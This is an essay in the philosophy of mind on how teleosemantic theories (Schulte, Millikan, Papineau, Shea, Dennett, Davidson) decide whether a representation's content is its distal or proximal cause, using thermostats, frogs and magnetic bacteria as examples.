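### Schulte's three conditions

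Schulte kept Neander's idea that content depends on what a system evolved to respond to. He replaced the rule about information with three conditions, which use the notion of a *normal cause*, a cause of the type that was at work when selection favored the system:

1. A constancy mechanism must produce the state.
2. The state represents its most natural normal cause, which for Schulte means the least disjunctive one.
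3. If several normal causes are equally natural, the state represents the nearest of them.

A constancy mechanism keeps an approaching tennis ball looking the same size. In Schulte's example, which Balthazar quotes, an object one centimeter high activates the toad's T5(2) cells whether its image on the retina spans 2 degrees or 32. An object of that size is present every time, though no single kind of image is. The second condition then excludes the disjunction of all the images. In the potassium case, the third condition selects being red over being rich in potassium, because the two properties are equally natural and red is the nearer cause.

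The order of the last two conditions matters. If nearness came first, the image on the retina would always beat the object.

A thermostat with one strip fails the first condition, because the same room produces different states when the strip's temperature varies. It therefore has no distal content, as Dretske also concluded in 1986. But we can build a thermostat with a simple constancy mechanism. Suppose that whenever the furnace is running, the anticipator (the heater near the strip) warms the strip by 4 degrees and a circuit subtracts 4 from the strip's reading. The thermostat calls for heat when the corrected reading is below 19. A room at 18 degrees now produces the same state whether the strip is at 18 with the heater off or at 22 with the heater on, so the cold room is common to both cases even though the strip's temperature differs.

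Garson objects that the first condition is a special case of Dretske's. As Garson understands constancy mechanisms, they work within a single sense, while Dretske also allowed mechanisms that combine several senses. Yet Schulte argues for constancy mechanisms on the ground that no one stimulus is always present, which is Dretske's argument for the broader class. Garson compares this to arguing that knowledge requires *justified* true belief while giving only the reasons for requiring true belief.

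Garson allows that Schulte may have wanted to explain only sensory states, not states that combine the senses, but he still prefers the more general theory. The objection is minor, since Schulte could drop the restriction and keep the other two conditions.

There may be a better reason to require constancy, one that does not depend on the distality problem. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness* (de Sá Pereira, 2023) presents Tyler Burge's argument that constancies separate perception from merely registering information. Saying that a magnetic bacterium represents water with little oxygen, for example, adds nothing to the explanation of what it does. De Sá Pereira holds that calling a thermostat's states representations trivializes the notion in the same way. A tiger that tracks a deer through changing light and distance is different, because its behavior follows the deer and not any one pattern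 of stimulation. Ned Block, however, doubts that constancies and genuine perception coincide. The argument also gives a reason to say that the tiger represents something, but does not explain why it represents the deer and not the long list of patterns that the deer produces.

Schulte relies on naturalness to rule out disjunctive contents. Garson agrees that contents should not be disjunctive in these cases, but thinks Schulte simply added a rule to get the right answer, because the rule does not follow from a deeper principle about content or from any difference between kinds of animals. Garson would instead combine Neander's theory with Dretske's appeal to learning.

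Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replied that Garson's criticisms fail and that the alternative has two problems, one empirical and one about changing response functions. The second resembles Slater's point that slow learning might give a state a series of functions. But a problem for Dretske's solution does not justify the naturalness condition.

### What stays constant in the light

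The argument from constancy assumes that no feature of the stimulation stays constant when the distal cause does. Balthazar argues that this is false of color vision, because the visual system can achieve constancy only by detecting something in the light that stays constant.

Suppose a viewer sees only two surfaces. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it. Surface B is gray and reflects half. The light reaching the eye from each surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the proportion it reflects. Suppose also that the viewer's visual system treats the brightest region as white, a simple rule that psychologists once proposed as a real mechanism.

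| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

In the first two rows, A looks white although the light from it has halved. This is color constancy, and no single amount of light explains why A looks white in both rows. But in both rows the light from A is the brightest in the scene, which is a condition of the light rather than the surface. This condition is present whenever the viewer correctly sees something as white, and also in the third row, where the viewer mistakes gray for white. If the state represents "this region is the brightest", it is accurate in the third row too.

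By Schulte's own test, being the brightest region is a normal cause of the state, and unlike the disjunction of retinal images, it does not seem to be a list. Balthazar concludes that the content is indeterminate between the surface and the light. The result is worse for Schulte than indeterminacy, because if the two are equally natural, his third condition favors the nearer cause and the state represents the light.

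The same kind of rival arises for the thermostat that corrects for its heater. Whenever it calls for heat, the strip's temperature minus the heater's contribution is below 19. This is a fact about the parts inside the case, and it holds even if someone has put ice on the strip in a warm room. More generally, a constancy mechanism's only input is the stimulation, so some feature of the stimulation must determine its output.

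Balthazar admits that the rule about the brightest region would produce many illusions in natural scenes, and that real visual systems use much more complicated features of the light. Balthazar takes the simple rule to stand in for these. But the more complicated the feature, the more reason Schulte has to call it unnatural, so Balthazar's argument needs a further reason to think that the color of a surface is no more natural than a complicated feature of the light.

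### Is there an independent reason to bar disjunctions?

Balthazar gives that further reason by considering how a colored surface absorbs light. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy and a vacant higher level. If the gaps in some material are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts, the material absorbs light of about those energies and reflects the rest. Absorption therefore depends on a relation between two energies, much as being the brightest region depends on a relation between amounts of light. If relations are unnatural, the surface and the light are both unnatural. Some philosophers, however, count relations such as spatial distance as perfectly natural.

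Schulte could say instead that the viewer represents the surface's *reflectance*, its disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, whatever mechanism produces it. But many mechanisms can give a surface the same reflectance, including the energies of electrons, the vibration of molecules and structures about as small as a wavelength of light. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis argued that a property with such varied physical bases is relatively unnatural, because it corresponds to a long disjunction of them. Fodor, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine disagreed.

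This dispute affects the thermostat because countless arrangements of moving molecules would put a room at 18 degrees. If we count physical bases, "the room is at 18 degrees" is far more disjunctive than "sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped". We can't judge by wording either. An alarm that goes off below 5 degrees and above 35 represents "too cold or too hot", which we could also describe without "or" as "outside the safe range".

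A theory also can't ban disjunctive contents altogether. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of *metamers*, surfaces that reflect light differently but produce the same response in the eye. If colors are ways of reflecting light, the resulting state is naturally described as representing one color or the other. Schulte's condition can allow such contents because it is only a preference for the least disjunctive normal cause, but applying it requires a way to determine which cause is least disjunctive.

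A better measure of naturalness is how much a property helps to explain. The temperature of a room helps to explain how fast tea cools, whether people shiver and what every thermometer in the room reads. The fact that one of two particular sensors has tripped explains little except why the relay closes. This gives us a reason to count temperature as one property and D as a list, whether or not we want the thermostat to represent the room. But some proximal conditions also do well on this measure. The current in the relay's coil, for example, explains the coil's magnetic field and warmth as well as why the relay closes. Unless we count the coil as part of the relay's own state, Schulte's third condition would make the current the content.

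Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, uses natural kinds in a different way. He imagines a creature that grabs anything orange and round, which is usually a peach. A theory might say that its internal state represents something orange and round, a peach, or food. Martínez proposes to build the content out of these candidates instead of choosing one. They belong to a *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. On his proposal, the state represents the cluster whose properties the creature's detector relied on as the detector spread through the population. Martínez thinks much of the explanation of content must then come from a theory of what kinds of things there are.

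For the kangaroo rat, this idea supports the snake over the list of stimuli, because the snake explains why the stimuli occur together and the list does not. Likewise, the sensors on opposite walls tend to trip together because mixing air keeps the two sides of the room at similar temperatures. D and the current in the coil do not explain this, since both result from the sensors' tripping. Similarly, the color of surface A explains why the light from it stays the brightest as uniform lighting dims.

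We could therefore replace naturalness with a rule that a state represents the nearest condition that explains why its stimuli occur together. This would exclude the open window, because rooms also get cold when the windows are shut. The rule would not settle what the state of a thermostat with one strip represents, because that thermostat has only one kind of stimulus and so no pattern to explain.

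The reason for the rule concerns explanation, and a critic could accept every one of these explanations without accepting the rule. A snake explains why certain sights and sounds go together, but that alone does not show that the rat's state is *about* the snake. The critic can say that the state is about the sights and sounds, which the snake merely causes.

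## Choosing the content by what the state is used for

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a counterexample to the idea that a state represents whatever explains why its stimuli occur together. A hypothetical rainforest frog spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants. The plants explain why these stimuli occur together, but spawning succeeds in any suitable pool, so the frog would make no mistake by spawning in one outside a plant. Shea concludes that the frog's state represents water and not pitcher plants.

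On this approach, a state's content is the condition that must hold for the behavior it guides to succeed. Philosophers call the part of a system that uses a state to guide behavior the state's *consumer*. When the kangaroo rat is in state R, its consumer makes it jump. However snakelike the pattern on the rat's retina, the jump saves it from a bite only if there is a snake, so on this approach R represents a snake. A critic who says that R represents sights and sounds must explain how jumping away from them benefits the rat.

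### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, and swim in the direction the magnets point. Oxygen is toxic to these bacteria. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north lies downward as well as northward, and deeper water contains less oxygen, so the magnets lead the bacteria to safety. The direction of the magnets therefore correlates with magnetic north, deeper water and water low in oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up into water with more oxygen and die.

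Dretske did not think this was clearly a mistake. He says, in a passage that Brandom quotes, that the bacterium's sensory mechanism is "functioning perfectly well" as the bar magnet draws it into toxic water. The magnets have lined up with the local magnetic field, as they always do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske provisionally concluded that we can describe the magnets' function in two ways, which led him to modify his theory. The bacterium has misrepresented its surroundings if the magnets' function is to indicate water low in oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the local field.

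Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first consumer-based theories in 1984, thought we could choose between these descriptions. She asks what past consumers did that helped consumers of that kind to survive and spread, and then what relation between the state and the world this required. In the bacterium, the consumer is whatever propels it. Swimming where the magnets pointed helped ancestral bacteria because there was little oxygen there. The state therefore represents the direction of water low in oxygen, and it is false when a bar magnet produces it.

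Brandom explains this reasoning with an example adapted from Sober. A device lets only small marbles through, and all the small marbles happen to be red. The device still selects *for* size and not for color, because a small blue marble would get through and a large red one would not. Likewise, if magnetic north had led to water rich in oxygen, bacteria that followed it would have died out. The reversed magnets of southern bacteria fit this account, because the bacteria benefit from the lack of oxygen, whichever way the field points.

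Millikan also avoids Dretske's demand for perfect reliability. The magnets need only have led to safe water often enough for the bacteria to benefit.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether Millikan's theory excludes proximal stimuli. A frog must detect a fly to eat it, and it normally does so only if light from the fly forms an image on its retina. So the explanation of how past frogs got fed includes the image as well as the fly.

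We can answer this by separating what makes the state occur from what makes the resulting response succeed. Suppose an electrode puts a frog into the state that makes it snap, and a fly happens to be where it snaps. The frog eats, although there was no image of the fly. If there is an image but no fly, the frog doesn't eat. Once the state has occurred, success depends only on the fly. Millikan asks what past success required, which doesn't clearly separate the two, because the frogs that succeeded in the past needed the image too.

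### What the heating is for

The same reasoning favors the room's temperature as what a thermostat's state represents. When the contact closes, the furnace starts and warms the room, which is useful only if the room is cold. If ice on the strip closes the contact while the room is at 22 degrees, the furnace wastes fuel and makes the room too hot. The closed contact therefore represents the room as cold, and in this case it misrepresents the room. Unlike Dretske's argument from several channels, this argument works for a thermostat with a single strip.

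It also counts against the disjunctive stimulus D, "at least one sensor has tripped". In the thermostat with two sensors and occasional false trips, the room is cold in about 98 percent of the relay's closings and warm in the other 2 percent. D holds in all of them. This perfect correlation made D a strong rival, but it also means that D cannot explain why the heating was useful in most cases and wasteful in the rest, whereas the room's temperature can.

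Success also gives us a reason to say that the contact represents whether the room needs more heat, and not simply whether it is below the setting. When the anticipator opens the contact early, it keeps the temperature steady, as the householder wants, so we need not call the early opening an error.

All of this assumes that the heating is for the room. The furnace also warms the strip, so we could describe the thermostat as a device for keeping its own strip near 19 degrees. On that description, the furnace responds correctly when ice cools the strip, because the warmer air helps melt the ice and bring the strip back to 19. The description seems perverse only because householders want to heat the room, not the strip. In the bacterium, survival takes the place of the householder's wishes, so Millikan can explain its content without relying on anyone's purposes.

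### How far along the chain success reaches

Papineau (2016) states the idea generally in *Teleosemantics*. If a consumer responds to a state R with behavior B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B causes E.

Papineau's example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which look up at one alarm call, look down at another and run into the trees at a third. Looking up helps if there is an eagle, so the first call means that there is an eagle. It would mean this even if clouds and airplanes caused most of these calls. A monkey loses very little by looking up needlessly but may die if it misses an eagle, so the calls could be useful, and mean "eagle", while being poor evidence of eagles.

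The difficulty is that success has many stages. Catching an insect benefits a frog only if the insect reaches its stomach and the nutrients reach its blood, and this benefit matters to natural selection only if the frog goes on to reproduce. The state that makes the frog snap might therefore represent an insect, something to fill the stomach, a source of nutrients or an aid to reproduction. The thermostat has the same difficulty, because people warm rooms to be comfortable. If the closed contact represented that someone was about to feel cold, it would be false whenever the house was empty.

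Papineau once accepted that the frog's state was indeterminate between an insect, a stomach filler and a source of nutrients. He changed his mind because of Neander's notion of a *specific function*, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have when we treat it as a single part of some larger system. The heart pumps blood and thereby circulates oxygen. If the lungs fail, oxygen does not circulate, but the heart is not at fault, so its specific function is only to pump. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog cannot swallow. We need to mention the state that triggers the snap only when we explain how this system works, so the state represents an insect rather than a stomach filler or a source of nutrients.

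By the same reasoning, we can explain how a warm room makes people comfortable without mentioning the thermostat's contact, but we have to mention the contact to explain how the heating system controls the room's temperature. The contact's content therefore concerns the room. This conclusion depends on treating the contact and the furnace together as the consumer, a system for controlling the temperature. The furnace's own function is to produce heat, which it can do just as well in a warm room, so if the furnace alone were the consumer, we could infer nothing about the room from its success.

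The condition that makes a behavior succeed can also be one that has no effect on the animal's senses. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valleys at dawn. After a mutation, red things cause a state in some kimu that makes them approach those things. These kimu climb hills to see the red sunrise, so they escape the snorf and leave more descendants. On Papineau's theory, the state represents something like "no snorf this way", although a kimu might not recognize a snorf in front of it. Pietroski thought it obvious that the state represents red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

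Papineau replies that Pietroski's intuition depends on imagining that the kimu have general-purpose vision. If the same state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, their success in all these tasks would depend on the state correlating with red things, and it might well represent red. But if it only keeps them away from snorf, there is less reason to object to reading it as "no snorf this way". The magnetic bacterium is a real case in which the proposed content does not cause the state, since the oxygen in the water does not turn the magnets. Anyone who thinks a state can represent only its causes must therefore reject Millikan's reading of the bacterium as well as Papineau's reading of the kimu.

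### Shea's unmediated explanations

Shea keeps the link between content and success but does not require a consumer. It may be impossible to say which part of a brain is the consumer of a given state, because many parts affect one another. His theory begins with what the whole system achieves. It applies only to fairly simple states, not to beliefs or conscious experiences.

A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external circumstances. The outcome must also have a history in which natural selection favored it, the system learned to produce it through feedback, or it helped an organism to stay alive. Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but he does not use these to explain original content.

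A state correlates with many things, and its content is the condition whose correlation with it plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. A state's correlation with a condition C plays only a *mediated* role if the explanation also depends on C's correlation with something else. For example, the firing of a cell in the frog's retina correlates with a pattern of light and shadow on the retina and, less closely, with the presence of a fly at a certain place. The correlation with the pattern helps to explain how the frog catches flies only if we add that such patterns usually come from flies. The correlation with the fly helps to explain this without any such addition, so the firing represents a fly at that place.

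This directly answers the argument that a state represents its closest correlate. The relay's correlation with D explains how the thermostat heats cold rooms only because the sensors tend to trip in cold rooms, whereas its correlation with the room's being cold explains this without a further link. Shea agrees that disjunctions are poor candidates for content because they seldom belong in causal explanations, but he does not need this point to exclude D.

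Shea asks how the relay's correlation with the room, once it exists, helps the thermostat do its job. How the sensors bring about that correlation is a separate question. This distinction answers a possible objection that the relay's correlation with the room is mediated too, because it depends on the sensors.

Shea's theory can also give different contents to different parts of a system. His example is a robot that moves along a line to a charger. An internal register tracks the robot's position. The robot subtracts this reading from the charger's stored position, and the difference sets the speed of its wheels. If the charger is 10 meters along the line and the register always reads 2 meters too high, the robot stops at 8 meters and gets no power. The register represents the robot's position, the difference represents its distance from the charger, and the register's error explains why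 the robot fails.

Shea suggests testing which correlation matters by asking what would happen if we changed its strength. If the state correlated more strongly with its content, the system should succeed more often. We can apply a version of this test to the thermostat with two sensors. We count the relay as successful if it is closed in a cold room or open in a warm one. As before, the room is cold half the time, and each sensor trips with probability 0.8 in a cold room and 0.01 in a warm one.

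| Condition that the relay follows perfectly | How often the relay succeeds |
|---|---|
| Sensor 1 has tripped | 89.5% |
| Sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped (D) | 97.0% |
| The room is cold | 100% |

The relay already follows D perfectly but succeeds only 97 percent of the time. It would succeed less often if it followed sensor 1 more closely. The remaining failures would disappear only if it followed the room's temperature more closely. Shea presents the test as fallible evidence and applies it only to natural properties. Without that restriction, the best candidate might be something like "the room is cold and nothing in the thermostat is broken".

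It is less clear that an ordinary thermostat has a task function at all. Shea counts 19.5, 20 and 20.5 degrees as one type of input, so a mechanism would have to respond to something else as well, such as brighter light, to respond to two. A thermostat with one strip therefore seems to lack the range of inputs that a task function requires. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, also concludes that a thermostat has no task function on Shea's theory, but on the grounds that it cannot persist in its task when something gets in the way. If one part breaks, the whole device stops working, so on Salay's account the parts explain everything it does.

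A thermostat with sensors on opposite walls can keep working after one sensor fails, so Salay's reason no longer applies. Shea's definition doesn't settle whether two sensors of the same kind provide two types of input. But like Dretske, Shea gives us little reason to attribute content to a device with only one way of detecting anything, unless a designer's purposes count.

### How much indeterminacy Shea accepts

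Shea's appeal to causal explanation rules out several candidates for what the frog's state represents. The content is not "small black thing", because being small and black is not what makes the thing nourishing to the frog. Nor is it "something that promotes fitness", because this only restates that catching the thing was useful, without explaining why. Some critics of Millikan have argued that a theory based on success would make the content absurdly specific, such as "food that is not infected, with no crow standing by". Shea replies that causal explanations do not normally list everything that could have gone wrong but did not.

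This still leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and Shea sees no reason to prefer either. He also leaves open whether "fly" would include other flying invertebrates. He thinks we should expect this imprecision in a simple system, and that we would be claiming too much if our theory gave the frog a more exact content.

A state that serves more tasks can have a more exact content. People and other animals have a system for comparing the sizes of collections without counting. Its states correlate with the number of items and, less closely, with other things, such as their total surface area. Because the system helps with choices among many kinds of collection, the correlation with number explains its success across all of them. Shea says that if a fish used a similar system only to join the larger of two shoals, its states might represent the number of fish in a shoal and not number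 in general.

The thermostat's content is at least as inexact as the frog's. "The room is cold", "the room is below 19 degrees" and "the room needs heat" may explain the thermostat's success about equally well. But all three are conditions of the room, so accepting this indeterminacy gives us no reason to say that the thermostat represents its strip.

### Systems without a history

Millikan's, Papineau's and Shea's theories all make content depend partly on the past. Critics object with the case of Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a human being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman would walk and talk like anyone else, but natural selection did not shape its brain and it has not learned anything, so these theories seem to imply that none of its states has content.

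Shea finds Millikan's answer incomplete. Millikan holds that human beings belong to a kind defined by common descent and that Swampman does not belong to it, so we have no reason to expect generalizations about people to apply to him. Shea points out that Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a person would, because that generalization covers all physical objects. Millikan needs to explain why generalizations about content depend on ancestry when generalizations about falling do not.

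Shea's own answer uses two devices that, like Swampman, arise by chance but are simpler. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser reliably reaches a little to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. If neither has a history, we have no basis for saying that Catcher succeeds and Misser fails, since each reliably does what it does. If damage turned Catcher into a device just like Misser, we could not call that a failure either. Content is supposed to explain success and failure, so here it would have nothing to explain. Once such a device started to learn from the results of its movements, it would soon have a history and therefore content. Shea leaves open whether Swampman's conscious thoughts would have content from the start.

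This is persuasive about simple devices. If lightning assembled a thermostat in a field and hail then cooled its strip, we would have no reason to say the thermostat had made a mistake. A thermostat is not an organism and cannot learn, so it would acquire a function only when someone decided to use it. But Shea must then accept that this thermostat could be physically identical to one in a house and yet differ in content. That seems odd if content is supposed to explain what each device will do next, since both will do the same thing in the same surroundings, but less odd if content is supposed to explain whether the device is doing its job.

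Papineau mentions theories that tie content to success without appealing to history. On *success semantics*, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, a belief is true if acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires, wherever those desires came from. Swampman's beliefs could then have content immediately. Papineau says that if these theorists need to explain what having an end is, they might appeal to what keeps a body in equilibrium. But this would not help with the thermostat, because the furnace keeps both the room and the strip near a steady temperature.

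### The coin detector in Panama

Even when a state has a history, that history may not settle what the state represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a soft-drink machine, built in the United States, with a detector that accepts quarters and also certain worthless metal slugs. Dennett held that it detects quarters, and not "quarters or slugs of this kind", only because its makers and owners want it to detect quarters.

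Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition as a quarter, so ordinary vending machines cannot tell the two apart. The detector accepts quarter-balboas as readily as quarters, but to its Panamanian owner an American quarter now counts as a slug.

Dennett says that whether the machine recognizes its first quarter-balboa correctly or mistakes it for a quarter depends on how the machine came to be there. If a local drinks company chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it has recognized the coin correctly. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, but later ones will mean "quarter-balboa" once people start relying on it. Examining the machine would not settle the question, even if it contained a counter recording ten years of accepted quarters.

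Philosophers who disagree with Dennett about minds can accept all this, because a vending machine has only derived content. But Dennett thought that human thoughts also have only derived content. He imagined a person who wants to hibernate until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the hibernation capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its designer could not have foreseen. If its states still have only derived content because it exists to serve the sleeper, then by the same reasoning so do human thoughts, because natural selection shaped human beings in ways that preserve their genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett concludes that the functions of artifacts and organs and the contents of thoughts all depend on interpretation, and that there is no further fact about what they really are.

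Moving the detector to Panama makes it unclear *which* coin it represents, but gives no reason to think it represents only a disc of a certain size and weight. In either country, the owner loses a drink when the detector accepts a slug, so accepting one is an error.

If functions depend entirely on interpretation, however, we can also interpret the machine so that the disc is the content. A mechanic who tests the detector with metal blanks has good reason to say it is working correctly when it accepts one. Dretske said something similar about the bacterium and the bar magnet. On Dennett's view, the owner and the mechanic have different interests in the machine and need not disagree about any fact.

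Shea rejects this conclusion. He thinks causal explanations describe objective relations, so a theory based on them does not make content depend on anyone's interests. His argument is strong for the bacterium, whose ancestors survived because they reached water with little oxygen, whether or not anyone interpreted them. Dennett's view is more convincing where the history supports two candidate contents equally, as it does with "fly" and "flying nutritious object".

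### Whether an inexact content can explain anything

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists indeterminacy among the most important objections that naturalistic theories of content have not satisfactorily answered. Whether indeterminacy stops content from explaining behavior depends on which candidate contents remain. Suppose a frog goes hungry in a place full of small, dark, moving pellets. If its state represents flies, we can say that the frog keeps snapping because it misrepresents the pellets as flies. "Flying nutritious objects" gives nearly the same explanation, so it does not matter that we cannot choose between the two. If the state represented small, dark, moving things, it would be correct every time, and its content would not help to explain why the frog goes hungry. It would likewise matter if we could not choose between magnetic north and water low in oxygen as the content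 of the bacterium's state.

Salay doubts that content explains behavior, even when the content is exact. A group of neurons could lose its correlation with the world and keep playing the same role in the brain, so its physical properties, rather than its content, seem to cause the behavior. Dennett can accept that descriptions in terms of content are useful without supposing that content causes anything. Salay also objects that Shea shows only that such descriptions do better than a detailed list of physical causes, and does not compare them with other general explanations, such as those of dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system changes over time without treating any of its states as representations.

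Salay is right about individual movements, because a strip cooled by ice closes the contact in the same way as a strip cooled by the room. Shea, however, uses content to explain why the result is sometimes good and sometimes bad. Yet we can explain this without content, by saying that the furnace came on and the room was, or was not, cold.

Shea's best reply is that content lets us see what different processes have in common. If an animal responds to a predator's shape, sound and smell in the same way, a list of physical causes gives three explanations. Saying that the animal represents a predator gives a single explanation, which also covers why the response is useful in each case. But a thermostat with a single strip has only one process to describe. Once we have said that the cold bent the strip and the strip closed the contact, it is hard to see what we would add by saying that the strip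 represented the room.

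## Choosing the content through other speakers and through inference

Most of the theories so far look for content in a single system's wiring, its history or what its behavior achieves. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a creature considered alone could never settle which cause its states represent. However complex its responses were, they could not show that it was reacting to events at a distance "rather than, say, on its skin". He held that a creature has thoughts about the world only if it has communicated with another creature about things they both perceive. Brandom also ties content to a community of speakers, but he thinks a claim gets its content from its *inferential role*, which is what follows from the claim, what it follows from and what it excludes.

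### Where the lines to two creatures meet

*Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy 2003) explains Davidson's proposal with a Robinson Crusoe who has always lived alone. He tends to say "banana" when he sees one. Both the banana and the pattern of stimulation on his eyes cause him to say it, and Davidson thought that nothing about Robinson determines which of them he is talking about. Then Friday arrives. He also responds to bananas, and he notices that Robinson does. Each man's stimulation causes only his own response, but the banana causes both responses. Davidson called this *triangulation*. The two men are at two corners of a triangle, and their thoughts are about what is at the third, where the causal chains to them meet.

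James (2016), in *Triangulation, the Third Dogma, and the Problem of Objectivity*, traces the proposal to a dispute between Davidson and W. V. O. Quine about translation. Quine thought a translator should match sentences to the sensory stimulation that prompts them, while Davidson thought they should be matched to objects. Dagfinn Føllesdal pointed out a difficulty for Davidson. Suppose a translator suspects that "gavagai" means "there is a rabbit", and asks "Gavagai?" when a tree is hiding a rabbit from the native speaker. The speaker says no. If the rabbit is the relevant stimulus, this answer counts against a correct translation, unless the translator can explain it as an error. Quine avoided this difficulty because the speaker's sensory stimulation came from the tree, not the rabbit. Davidson had to explain how error is possible because he chose the distal cause.

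### Two speakers and two sensors

The triangle resembles the thermostat with sensors on opposite walls because both have two causal chains that start from one distal cause. But the thermostat's chains meet at the relay, so the disjunctive stimulus, "sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped", lies between the room and a single response. Two speakers produce two responses, and "stimulation of Robinson or of Friday" does not cause both. If only Robinson can see the banana, the disjunction is true but Friday says nothing.

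Suppose the speakers have the same probabilities as the sensors. There is a banana half the time. Each speaker says "banana" with probability 0.8 when there is one, independently of the other, and never says it otherwise, so each speaks with an overall probability of 0.4. If their responses were unrelated, both would speak with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, but they actually do so with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The banana explains the difference, because once we know there is one, we learn nothing more about one speaker's response from the other's.

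The disjunction does not explain the correlation between the two speakers' responses. Given that at least one speaker has received the stimulation, each speaks with probability 0.4 / 0.48 ≈ 0.83. If their responses were then independent, both would speak with probability 0.69, but the actual probability is 0.32 / 0.48 ≈ 0.67. The responses are still dependent because if Robinson has not received the stimulation, Friday must have. The disjunctive stimulus is therefore a poor alternative to the banana as the common cause of what the two speakers say.

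However, a critic can apply the disjunctive reading to one speaker at a time. Many different stimulations would prompt Robinson to say "banana", and Montminy groups them together as the *stimulus-cause* of his sentence. Whenever Robinson says it, one of these stimulations has occurred. The same is true of Friday and his own set of stimulations. Friday may also find Robinson's responses similar only through the stimulation they produce in Friday. We therefore need a reason to think that what each speaker means depends on the cause he shares with the other.

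A shared cause is not enough to settle what a state represents. Suppose a room has a thermostat with one strip, and someone hangs a second thermostat, with its own heater, on the opposite wall. The causal chains to the two devices meet in the room, but it would be strange if adding the second changed what the first represents. Davidson could agree, since thermostats do not communicate.

### Too many common causes

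The causal chains also seldom meet in only one place. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) describes two people who make the same exclamation while watching the news. The chains leading to them meet at the television screen, but they also share earlier causes, including the signal, the studio and the reported events. Davidson suggested choosing the *nearest* shared cause. Ludwig (2020) objects in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* that this would select the light in front of the screen, although the viewers may well be talking about an earthquake on the other side of the world. The thermostat with both sensors in one plastic case raised the same difficulty, because the chains from the room met in the air inside the case.

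Ludwig argues that watching the news together every night would not help, because similar broadcasts reach the viewers through similar causal chains each time. Disjunctive causes also become candidates again if we may group events however we like. Davidson replied that people naturally find some things similar, such as the appearances of cows, and interpret one another accordingly. That may well be how people interpret one another, but Davidson wanted to show how facts about behavior and its causes determine what people think, and what people find similar is already a fact about their psychology. Ludwig adds that an animal able to detect magnetic fields might group things quite differently.

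### Whether communication makes the difference

Davidson's defenders can accept that the triangle alone does not determine content. Ludwig reports that Claudine Verheggen distinguishes *primitive* triangulation, as when two lions respond to the same gazelle, from *linguistic* triangulation between speakers. Verheggen holds that primitive triangulation is no better than solitude at determining content, because a creature on its own already has several responses with a similar cause. It can look at a table, turn away and look again, or see a thing and then touch it.

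Verheggen emphasizes how speakers settle disagreements. Suppose two people who have been picking blackberries come to a bush with no berries on it. One says that it is the same bush as before, now bare, and the other says that they have taken a wrong turn. A solitary forager could adopt either view, and it would seem right to her. The pair have to work out which of them is mistaken, so they need the idea that something can seem to be the case without being so. James interprets Davidson in much the same way. Animals are born finding certain distal objects similar, but this does not let them distinguish things that are similar from things that merely seem so. According to James, triangulation makes that distinction possible only when it involves language.

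Briscoe (2007), in *Communication and Rational Responsiveness to the World*, replies that a disagreement requires responses that already have content. If Robinson makes one noise and Friday makes another, they may just have different dispositions to make noises. Having Friday check what Robinson says against the world does not help, because Friday is another observer, and if Robinson's responses cannot be about distant things, Friday's cannot either.

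Ludwig uses a thought experiment to argue that adding a second person would not exclude any interpretations. Robin is a chance duplicate of a human being, like Swampman, and lives alone on a desert island. Suppose a bizarre interpretation fits everything Robin does and would do, so her behavior does not determine what she is thinking about. If a duplicate of her best friend appears on the other side of the island, a corresponding interpretation will fit his behavior too. When they meet and argue about a blackberry bush, the two bizarre interpretations should still agree with each other, as the two ordinary ones do. The argument suggests that if Robin's thoughts are indeterminate, meeting a friend will not make them determinate, but it does not show that they are indeterminate.

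Montminy raises a related doubt about timing. Robinson looks at a banana and says a word just before he first meets Friday, and does the same, in otherwise identical circumstances, after they have talked. According to Davidson, only the later remark is about a banana. But meeting Friday was not supposed to teach Robinson to attend to more distant things, so it is hard to see why it should change what his word is about. It would be more plausible to require only that Robinson *could* take part in triangulation, but then someone who had always lived alone could have thoughts about bananas.

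### Stimulations that come from bananas

Montminy also describes a proximal content that none of Robinson's conversations with Friday would rule out. If Robinson's word meant any stimulation in its stimulus-cause, he would be right whenever he used it, even about a wax banana. So Montminy suggests that "banana" refers to *stimulations originating from a banana*. A stimulation from a wax banana does not count, however similar it is to one from a real banana, so Robinson is wrong about wax bananas on this interpretation too. For the thermostat, the corresponding content would be something like "the strip has been cooled by a cold room", which is false when ice has cooled the strip.

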